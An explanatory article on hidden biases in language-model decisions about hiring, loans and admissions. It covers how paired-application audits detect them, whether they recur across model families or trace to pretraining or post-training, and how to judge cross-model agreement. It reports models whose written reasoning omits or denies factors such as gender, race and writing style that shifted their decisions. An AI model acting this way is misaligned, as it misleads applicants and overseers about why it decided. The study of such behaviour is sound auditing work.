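# Are hidden influences on AI decisions shared across model families or produced by specific training choices?

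## What a hidden influence is and where in training it could come from

Employers use large language models, AI systems that generate text, to screen job applications. These models often write out their reasoning before deciding, but the decision can depend on things the reasoning doesn't mention. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race or gender. For 63 résumés, the model chose an interview under one name and a rejection under the other. Karvonen and Marks found no acknowledgement of race or gender in the reasoning for those decisions.

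*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such reasoning from university admissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an application from a student with perfect grades and an SAT score of 1130, who had founded a computer club and ran a lawn-care business. When the student was named Christopher Taylor, the model called the SAT score a "significant hurdle" and rejected the application. When the name was changed to Christina Taylor, with pronouns to match, the model wrote that the score might not fully reflect her potential, called her activities exceptional, and admitted her. Either assessment would seem sensible on its own.

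A hidden influence is a feature of the input that systematically shifts a model's decision without the model citing it as a reason in its stated reasoning. Stated reasoning is the chain of thought or explanation the model writes before or with its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues call this influence an unverbalized bias and define it with a test on paired applications. For each of $N$ applications, an auditor prepares one version with the feature and one with its opposite. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, and $n_-$ the number in which it accepts only the other. The feature influences the decision if $n_+$ and $n_-$ differ by more than chance would explain. The influence is hidden if the model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decisions differ. Dismissing the applicant's name as irrelevant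 counts as citing it, but only repeating the name does not.

The effect size is the difference in acceptance rate between the two versions. Pairs with the same decision on both sides cancel out, so the effect size equals $(n_+ - n_-)/N$. If 70 of 1,000 pairs flip towards the feature ($n_+$) and 40 flip against it ($n_-$), the effect size is 3 percentage points, although 110 decisions changed. Many of those 110 changes may be due to chance, because model outputs are partly random and the same application can get a different answer on a second try. The Taylor pair alone therefore proves very little. Evidence of an influence requires many pairs, with clearly more flips in one direction than the other.

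The term is descriptive and covers influences that people might approve of. A lender might be content for a model to give weight to careful writing, but if the model does so without citing it, that is still a hidden influence. An influence can also work in different directions in different tasks. The interview decisions that Karvonen and Marks studied favoured women, whereas *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions of matched résumés.

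### How developers build a model

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which is fluent and knows a great deal but tends to continue the text of a question instead of answering it. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so they give a sense of the scale involved. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model,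 and everything after them took about nine.

All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on requests paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than teaching new ones. Preference training often follows. People rank answers to the same request, and the developer uses these rankings to train a separate reward model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes its own answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

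*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes two training methods that don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers with a fixed rule, for instance by checking whether an answer meets a stated constraint. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs or token probabilities of a "teacher" model.

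The training stages overlap, which makes it harder to trace an influence to one of them. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining data, so the base model was trained on data typical of post-training before that stage began. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then through both again, with the second round of fine-tuning using the model's own best outputs. A reward model is normally a language model that its developer has retrained to give scores, so its own pretraining can affect another model's post-training through those scores.

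A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Its members usually share much of their data and methods. A model's lineage is the base model it came from, plus any models whose outputs were used to train it. The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 belong to one family and, at each size, descend from the same base model. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 32B is harder to classify because DeepSeek trained an Alibaba base model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

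### Whether an influence is shared, and where it arose

Suppose an audit finds that a model favours applicants with a certain kind of name. This finding leaves open whether models from other developers do the same and at which stage of training the preference arose. Answering one question does not settle the other, because all four combinations can occur. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Arose in pretraining | Arose in post-training |
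|---|---|---|
| **Shared by many families** | Web text everywhere links certain first names to certain trades, and every base model picks up the link. | Several developers buy answer rankings from the same contractor, whose raters like formal cover letters. |
| **Specific to one family** | One developer's corpus includes the archive of a job board that favoured graduates of a single university. | One developer's reward model happens to score answers higher when they give career-changers a chance. |

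An influence can come from pretraining and still differ between model families. People tend to overlook this combination, at the lower left, because they assume that pretraining on the web gives every developer's models the same influences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama leaned towards words of individual achievement, like "Freedom", while those built on Gemma leaned towards words of attachment, like "Love". The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning process were identical, and it was already present in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models.

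Part of the explanation may be that web corpora overlap very unevenly. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama came from C4. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared Arabic corpora and found that CulturaX shared 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24, while a collection of academic PDFs shared almost nothing with the other corpora. Overlap can also be lopsided. In Tamil, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), CulturaX contains 58 percent of C4's text, but C4 contains only 7 percent of CulturaX's. These corpora are all public, but most commercial developers do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot measure their overlap.

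Models trained on different corpora can still be similar, though. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 small models that differed only in their pretraining data, testing how often each preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The overall profile stayed much the same, but particular biases varied. Leaving out Reddit, for example, brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Preferring one sentence to another is quite different from deciding on an applicant, but the result suggests that the influence of pretraining is partly broadly shared across models and partly dependent on the data used.

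Post-training can also make model families either differ or resemble each other. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models which country had behaved more justifiably in made-up disputes. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted in the direction one would associate with the developer's home country or region, though chance alone would match that count about one time in eight. Because preferences appeared in models whose bases had shown almost none, the result is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only draws out what is already there, but a base model may hold a leaning that the test fails to elicit. Post-training can make families alike when they are trained on the same data. Volunteers have fine-tuned both Llama 2 and Mistral, which come from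 unrelated developers, on the same two public instruction datasets.

### A simple model of where a score comes from

The two questions can share one equation, the standard two-way layout from statistics. Let $s_{bp}$ be the effect size of some influence in a model with base $b$ and post-training recipe $p$. Then

$$s_{bp} = \mu + \alpha_b + \beta_p + \gamma_{bp} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the part common to all the models, $\alpha_b$ the part due to the base, $\beta_p$ the part due to the post-training, $\gamma_{bp}$ their interaction (whatever a particular base and recipe produce together beyond the sum of their separate parts) and $\varepsilon$ the noise of training. Take two bases, A and B, and two recipes, 1 and 2, with these invented effect sizes in percentage points:

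| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| **Base B** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If we ignore noise, the common part is the overall average, 4. Base A adds 2 points and base B subtracts 2, while recipe 1 adds 1 and recipe 2 subtracts 1. Those parts alone would give base A with recipe 1 a score of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, but its score in the table is 8, so the interaction in that cell is +1. Changing from recipe 2 to recipe 1 doubles the influence on base A and doesn't change it on base B, as if recipe 1 amplified something that only base A had picked up.

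To isolate the base part, an auditor would compare the two bases under each recipe and average the gaps. The gap is 6 points under recipe 1 and 2 points under recipe 2, so the base part is 4 points. Comparing the two recipes on each base gives gaps of 4 points on A and 0 on B, so the recipe part is their average, 2 points. The difference between those two recipe gaps reflects the interaction. Developers mostly release their own base with their own recipe, so an auditor can usually compare only A with recipe 1 against B with recipe 2. That gap is 6 points, and the auditor can't tell how much of it comes from the base.

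The missing combinations of base model and instruction data have to be trained deliberately. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this through cross-tuning, which means fine-tuning each of two base models on its own instruction data and on the other's. If the instruction data produces the biases, models that share it should have similar biases, and if the base produces them, the similarity should be between models that share a base. In the paper's experiments, the base mattered more. The paper describes pretraining as creating a latent bias, which the fine-tuning data and chance then modify. If that is right, interactions between the base and the fine-tuning recipe should be common, since the recipe acts on whatever the base already contains.

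Measuring noise requires repeating the training with the same base and data but a different random seed. Yahia and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs of one small model that differed only in the seed, and the overall bias scores had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 points on their two benchmarks. But scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points across the ten runs. An influence that looks specific to one family could therefore be due to chance in a single run. Noise also affects some comparisons more than others. If each cell in the table above had a standard deviation of 1 point and came from a single run, the base difference of 4 would be four standard deviations from zero, but the interaction contrast, also 4, would be only two. Developers nearly always pretrain each base just once, so $\alpha_b$ includes the random variation from that run, and repeating the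 fine-tuning can't remove it.

None of this explains the common part. The 4 points are only an average over the models in the table, and could come from text that both corpora contain or from habits that both recipes instil. Testing more families shows whether their average is similar. Testing the two base models before post-training shows how much of the average came from each stage. If A scored 5 at that point and B scored 1, the average was already 3, and post-training added 1.

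The equation only adds up effects, and it ignores the fact that percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. If a model accepts 98 percent of applicants, a name can raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points. A training recipe whose only effect was to make one base model more lenient could therefore shrink that model's effect sizes, which could be mistaken for an interaction between the recipe and the base model.

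### Three meanings of "transfer"

People who say that an influence "transfers" between models may mean any of three things. One is recurrence, where unrelated models show the same influence. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues detected a hidden influence of gender on hiring decisions in five of seven models. This can happen without anything passing between the models, since similar training text or similar training methods would be enough to cause it.

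Another possible source is inheritance, where a model keeps an influence from the base model it was trained from. The reward models that Christian and colleagues studied appear to be an example, because their base models show the same leaning before any further training.

The remaining meaning is transmission, in which one model passes an influence to another through training data. The teacher model's outputs may show the preference openly or never mention it. When a student model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it, this is called subliminal learning. A reward model's scores could also transmit an influence, because training moves a model towards what the reward model rewards, even though the model being trained has no access to the reward model's parameters.

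An influence in a single model could have any of these three origins. If DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B favours certain names, it may have inherited that preference from Alibaba's base model or picked it up from DeepSeek-R1's text, or the preference may have arisen separately in both of those models. Researchers therefore need to trace how models are related before counting how many families share an influence. For example, volunteers trained both Llama 2 and Mistral further on the same two datasets, one of which was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. An influence found in both of the resulting models would look like agreement between two unrelated families, but both models might have picked it up from ChatGPT.

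## Measuring a hidden influence in one model and then in several

An auditor who already suspects an influence, such as gender, can test for it directly, as Karvonen and Marks did. Finding influences that nobody suspects is harder, because the auditor must propose candidates and test many of them without mistaking chance for an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues automated both steps. Their pipeline needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. Running it on seven models and three tasks (hiring, loan approval and university admissions) cost about $5,000, or roughly $97 for each hidden influence it found.

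### From applications to candidate influences

The pipeline first sorts a task's applications into ten clusters of similar text and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes "concepts", features that might sway a biased reader, such as the ethnicity a name suggests or the formality of the writing. o3 never sees the audited model's decisions, so chance patterns in them can't affect which concepts it proposes.

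For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding the feature to an application and one for removing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to produce the two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 pairs per concept on how cleanly they isolate the feature, and the pipeline keeps a concept only if at least three quarters of those pairs score 4 or 5 out of 5. The rating removed most of the hiring concepts. Of the 260 that o3 proposed, three were duplicates and 167 failed the rating, leaving 90.

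The pipeline next checks how often the audited model cites each concept as a reason for its decisions. The model judges the original applications, and GPT-5-mini looks through 200 of its answers for each concept. The pipeline drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of those answers. The remaining concepts go on to paired testing, which starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. At each stage, GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning only for pairs whose decisions flipped, because including the other pairs would dilute the citation rate. The pipeline then applies the 30 percent limit again.

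The exact limit matters little because most citation rates are either very low or very high. Among 1,185 combinations of concept and model with flipped pairs, only 8 percent had a rate between 20 and 40 percent. GPT-5-mini's errors are a bigger concern. On 100 answers that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 84 percent of the time, and it more often reported a citation that wasn't there than missed one that was. The pipeline therefore probably discards some influences that really are hidden.

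### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests whether gender affects a model's decisions by giving it a male and a female version of each of 1,336 résumés, the number in the hiring task. The model accepts only the male version in 40 pairs, accepts only the female version in 80, and makes the same decision on both versions in the other 1,216. If "male" is the feature under test, the effect size is (40 − 80)/1,336 = −0.030, or 3 percentage points in favour of women.

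McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if gender made no difference. Each of the 120 flips would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The expected split is 60 to 60, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{120}/2 \approx 5.5$, so 80 is 3.65 standard deviations above the expected number. Squaring this gives the test statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{(40-80)^2}{120} = 13.3$$

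Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 26 times in 100,000, so the p-value is 0.00026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the gap between the two counts before squaring it. Here that would give a test statistic of 12.7 and a p-value of 0.0004.

An auditor who tests 50 concepts at the usual 0.05 level should expect two or three false alarms even if none of the concepts matters. To limit false alarms, the Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. With 50 concepts, each p-value has to be below 0.05/50 = 0.001, so a p-value of 0.00026 passes. It would still pass with up to about 190 concepts, or about 135 with the more cautious formula.

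Checking the results repeatedly as the data come in also raises the chance of a false alarm, so the pipeline requires much stronger evidence early on. With 50 concepts, an auditor needs a p-value of about 0.000003 to stop at the halfway point. If the flips had split 20 to 40 by then, the p-value would be 0.01, and testing would continue. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once simulations show less than a 1 percent chance that it will ever reach significance. Arcuschin and colleagues report that these stopping rules together cut the cost by about a third.

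So gender influences this model, but whether the influence is hidden depends on how often the model cites gender as a reason in the 120 flipped pairs. If it does so in 15 of them (12.5 percent), the influence is hidden. If it does so in 50 (42 percent), the pipeline leaves the influence out of its results, even though the effect on applicants is the same.

All 52 influences that Arcuschin and colleagues reported passed the corrected test, yet 17 of them have published 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. This is because the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. For paired data, the right interval is one that uses the pairing. In the worked example, that interval runs from −4.6 to −1.4 points, whereas one that ignores the pairing would run from about −6.8 to +0.8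 if the model accepts half of all applicants.

### Which influences the seven models shared

The seven models, all released in 2025, came from five developers: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The table lists the models in which the pipeline found each hidden influence.

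| Influence | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favours women** | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini, GPT-4.1, QwQ, Claude | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini, GPT-4.1, Grok, QwQ | Gemini, GPT-4.1, QwQ |
| **Favours Black or other minority applicants** | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok, QwQ, Claude | QwQ, Claude | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude |
| **Favours minority religions** | | Claude | |
| **Favours Spanish speakers** | QwQ | | |
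| **Favours fluent English** | | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini | |
| **Favours formal writing** | | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | |

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. The preference for women appeared in all seven models in at least one task, and the preference for minority applicants appeared in all but Gemini. The influences in the lower rows seem much more specific to particular model families. All three models that favoured fluent English came from Google, and the two that favoured formal writing belong to one family.

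A blank cell doesn't mean that the influence is absent, so the blanks don't show that influences other than gender and race are specific to one developer.

### How to read an empty cell

A cell can be empty for several reasons, and they tell an auditor quite different things:

| Why the cell is empty | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| The model often cited the feature in its ordinary answers. | The model discusses the feature openly. Nobody tested whether it changes decisions. |
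| The model often cited the feature when its decision flipped. | The feature may well matter, and the model discloses it. |
| The flips didn't lean clearly one way. | Any effect is absent or too small for this test. |
| Nobody proposed the concept. | Nothing. |

Among the six models other than Grok, 47 percent of the concepts that didn't yield a reported influence failed the citation check on ordinary answers, and 36 percent failed the citation check on flipped pairs. Only 17 percent failed to reach significance. Arcuschin and colleagues label both of the last two rows of the table above "not significant". They proposed concepts once per task and used them for every model, so the last row mainly explains differences between tasks.

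The pipeline reported a hidden influence of Spanish ability only for QwQ-32B, where adding Spanish to a résumé raised acceptance by 4 points. It reported none for the other six models because they cited the language skill, so any influence was not hidden. In a follow-up on 200 résumés, adding Spanish raised acceptance by between 3.5 and 5 points in all four models tested (the two Gemmas, Gemini and Claude). None of those effects survived correction, and the sample was small. Still, they suggest that QwQ may have differed from the other models in not mentioning Spanish, and that the preference itself may be fairly common.

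A blank that does mean "not significant" can also mislead. Suppose two models have the same true preference, 3 points in favour of women, and each flips on about 9 percent of 1,336 pairs, as in the worked example. Each then has about a 64 percent chance of passing the corrected threshold of 0.001. The chance that only one passes is 46 percent, slightly higher than the chance that both pass. An auditor who reads the table as a list of which models have the influence would therefore often conclude that two models differ when their preferences are the same.

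It is better to compare the effect sizes directly. If a second model's flips split 48 to 72, its effect size is −1.8 points and its p-value is 0.03, which fails the correction. But the gap between the two models is only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so it is no evidence that they differ. A separate test is needed to determine whether several developers' models agree more than chance would explain.

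The set-up has to be the same too. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models for a one-word decision on whether to advance an applicant to a phone screen, changing only the name. Over 48,048 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gender gap of 0.03 points, effectively zero. Yet the same model favoured women in all three tasks in the table above, where it wrote out its reasoning first. The jobs and application formats also differed, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. When different researchers measure two models in different ways, a difference between the models could easily come from the measurement.

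Measuring one model is also not enough to characterise its family. In the same audit, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap of any model, while Llama 3.3 70B showed almost none.

### Having an influence and hiding it

Grok 4.1 Fast shows the distinction most clearly. The pipeline found 30 concepts that were hidden influences in at least one of the other six models, but only three of them were hidden influences in Grok. The other 27 didn't qualify, ten because Grok cited them and 17 because their effect wasn't significant.

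A model can cite a feature in one task and use it without mentioning it in another. In admissions, Grok mentioned applicants' likely minority status in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1 percent for Claude. It inferred ethnicity from surnames and wrote that an applicant "adds diversity value", although the prompt didn't mention diversity. The pipeline reported no hidden influences for Grok in admissions. But in hiring, Grok favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 points without citing race.

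Arcuschin and colleagues' data don't quite establish their claim that the racial bias operates identically in Grok and GPT-4.1 and that only the disclosure differs. Grok mentioned race so often that their pipeline dropped the concept before running any pairs, so the effect of race on Grok's admissions decisions is unknown. Gao and colleagues, who didn't filter out concepts that models mentioned, measured a gap of 0.4 points in favour of Black-sounding names in Grok's hiring decisions, which was not statistically significant after correction for 14 models.

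English proficiency, a better-measured case, was a hidden influence on loan decisions in the three Google models. When the researchers tested the same concept in hiring, it shifted acceptance by 21.5 points, more than three times the largest hidden effect in the study, and the model cited it in 79 percent of its answers. An audit that reported only hidden influences would have left out this much larger effect. The pipeline is designed to look for what the reasoning omits, so a list of hidden influences is a poor guide to which features matter most.

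A model can also cite a feature that didn't change its decision, so a citation doesn't show that the feature had much effect. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers increased a probability in the scenario they gave to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The model acknowledged the increase in 92 to 97 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases.

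Some citations deny a factor's influence instead of disclosing it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes dismissed an applicant's demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which still counts as a citation. If the demographics did sway the decision, a reader who believed that statement would be more misled than one who saw no mention of them.

How a feature reaches the model can also affect whether the model discloses its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). All 15 were more likely to follow a preference without saying so when it arrived in the output of a software tool. Implying the preference rather than stating it had the same effect in 28 of 30 comparisons. An auditor who signals ethnicity through a surname for one model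 and states it outright for another could therefore create a difference in disclosure unrelated to the models.

Chua and Evans gave models artificial hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence 59 percent of the time and ordinary models 7 percent. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether reasoning models are also more forthcoming about influences that nobody planted. They compared QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning. Both models descend from the same base.

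QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were almost equally open about what influenced their loan decisions. The citation checks removed 96 of QwQ's 99 significant concepts and 104 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 107, leaving three hidden influences in each. Both models favoured minority applicants. QwQ also favoured women, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct favoured formal writing, so that preference isn't confined to Gemma. The researchers suggest that reasoning training changes which hidden influences appear without making the model more open about its influences. The comparison uses one run of the pipeline per model, and a difference of one influence could easily be chance.

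The paired approach also works for answers other than yes or no. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models gave a lower probability of an AI bubble popping when the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than when the user mentioned one in OpenAI. An auditor would compare the average forecasts for the two versions of the question and check the reasoning for the company's name.

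### Why the influences point in one direction

Every hidden influence of gender in the study favoured women, and every hidden influence of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Excluding Grok, Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 such findings for gender and 21 for race or ethnicity.

These totals overstate the evidence because the pipeline often tested the same influence in several wordings. Claude's preference for women in hiring, for example, counts four times. The second total also includes one finding about religion among its 21. Counting each model once per task leaves 12 findings for gender and 10 for race or ethnicity, across six models from four developers. Even so, none of these findings shows the opposite preference.

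Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the same direction in eight models, but four of those were also in the later study, which reused their résumés. Their experiments are more useful for ruling out explanations. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and in short, simple prompts the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from a public careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning removed the gap, and telling the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back.

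The wording of one employer's page did not cause the preference. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, and a description of Palantir, with a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction. However, the warnings against bias remained in the prompts throughout.

Arcuschin and colleagues propose overcorrection as the explanation. Developers use post-training to stop models from treating marginalised groups worse, and the training may overshoot. They call this a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence for it. A proper test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. They also suggest varying the occupation, because their hiring task covered only software engineering and the preference for women might differ for nursing jobs.

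Some of Gao and colleagues' results fit the idea. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in their audit, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured White-sounding names or men, and most leaned the other way. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues interpret this as post-training first reversing a bias from the pretraining data and then moving towards neutrality.

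But that account rests on a single early model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which doesn't always behave that way. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested it on English loan applications, it favoured Black applicants over White ones by 5 points and female names by 3.3. The difference could come from the model version, since OpenAI released several, or from the tests, which differed in task, format and how they signalled race. The reversal between 2023 and 2024 may therefore partly reflect the hiring set-up as well as changes in training.

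Other audits have found bias in both directions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. The salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected favoured men, by $899 on average in GPT-4o-mini. If post-training did overshoot, it apparently did so in decisions about whom to accept but not in salary estimates. That is possible, since a salary estimate may reflect what the model has learned about actual pay, but nobody has tested it.

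### Checks on the pipeline and the problem of confounds

Much of the pipeline is random, so Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with five different seeds. A gender influence appeared in all five runs, fluent English and formal writing each appeared in four, and minority ethnicity appeared in only two. No influence changed direction between runs. It is therefore normal for an influence to appear in one run and not another, and most cells in the main results come from a single run.

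They also planted biases to see whether the pipeline would catch them. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour applicants with a certain feature, and either to hide this from its reasoning or to be open about it. Using 20 features in both directions gave 40 secret biases and 40 open ones. The pipeline caught 34 of the secret biases, always with the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the citation check counted related words as a citation. This is good evidence that the pipeline can distinguish hidden biases from open ones. It is much weaker evidence of sensitivity, because the secret instructions were to always approve one group and always reject the other, while the natural effects are only a few points.

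The most serious worry is that the paired versions differ in more than the feature being tested. Filtering by GPT-5.2's ratings removed 42 percent of all concepts for this reason. One attempt to vary the prestige of an applicant's school replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a community college associate degree, which also changed the level of the degree. Making a résumé longer or shorter nearly always added or removed accomplishments.

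Some confounds seem to remain. In one published example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a holiday loan application written in casual language and approved the formal version. The casual applicant wanted to "just relax", while the formal one wanted a "much-needed" holiday with family, so the model may have responded to the family as much as to the tone. Some of the Spanish versions also added experience of translating technical documents, which is a work qualification as well as a language skill. The follow-up on Spanish also tested French and German, which had little effect, and Mandarin, which had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 12B. This hints that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but the follow-up didn't include QwQ, the model where the influence first appeared.

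Changing names and pronouns gives a cleaner comparison, as long as nothing else changes with them. The male and female résumés that Keita and colleagues used also described the applicants differently, with words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a separate experiment, they varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

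Because four of the models were open-weight, Karvonen and Marks could also edit their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations over texts about Black applicants and over texts about White applicants, and treated the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". They found a gender direction the same way. Then, as the model judged résumés, they shifted every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1.

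The edit also removed most of the gap when college affiliation was the only clue to race. This test compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had derived the race direction from a separate set of artificial texts, so differences in the colleges' prestige or location are unlikely to explain the result. This is the strongest evidence that the models' representation of race itself drives these decisions. However, the edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 54 to 67 percent, so in that model it changed more than the treatment of one group relative to another.

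## Checking whether models from different developers agree more than chance

All seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues audited favoured women in at least one task, but they came from only five developers. If each developer's models were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way about one time in 16. A stronger test is to give many models the same items, calculate how often they would agree by chance, and check whether the excess agreement depends on developer, architecture, size or accuracy. Researchers have mostly done this with exam questions, whose answer keys let them set aside the questions on which models agree only because they are right.

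### The agreement to expect by chance

If two models each get 90 percent of a test right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), so they will agree on at least that many. Researchers therefore often look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer.

A four-option question has three wrong answers. If each model picks one of them at random, the chance that both pick a particular one is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. There are three ways to match, so

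$$P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong}) = 3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With $k$ options the chance is $1/(k-1)$, or 1/9 for a ten-option question. To compare tests with different numbers of options, an auditor can rescale the result as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). The rescaled value is 0 at chance and 1 if the models always make the same mistake.

However, some models prefer certain letters, so their wrong answers aren't random. If two unrelated models choose A in 60 percent of their mistakes and each of the other two wrong letters in 20 percent, their wrong answers match 44 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from letter preferences. When Ali rotated the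 options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Shuffling accounts for such habits by comparing one model's wrong answers with the other model's wrong answers to different questions. This preserves each model's preference for certain answer letters but removes any agreement about content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used this kind of baseline for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 50 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 38 percent by chance. Each comparison included at most 15 questions that both models got wrong, and one of the three was not statistically significant. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found a similar gap on questions about images,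 with 64 to 74 percent agreement compared with 26 to 27 percent after shuffling.

Models also choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose that on every question, three quarters of wrong answers go to one option and the rest divide equally between the other two. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will then choose the same option 59 percent of the time. Whether this agreement counts as chance depends on what the auditor wants to know. If models favor the option because they have all learned the same misconception, that misconception is the kind of shared influence an auditor is looking for.

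Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared each pair among 38 models with a baseline estimated from the other 36, which was how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. This baseline shows whether a particular pair agrees unusually often, but it hides mistakes that all the models share. If every model that fails a question chooses B, the expected rate of matching is 100 percent and no pair can exceed it. The 1/3 baseline is better for finding influences common to all the models, although it also counts preferences for particular answer letters as agreement.

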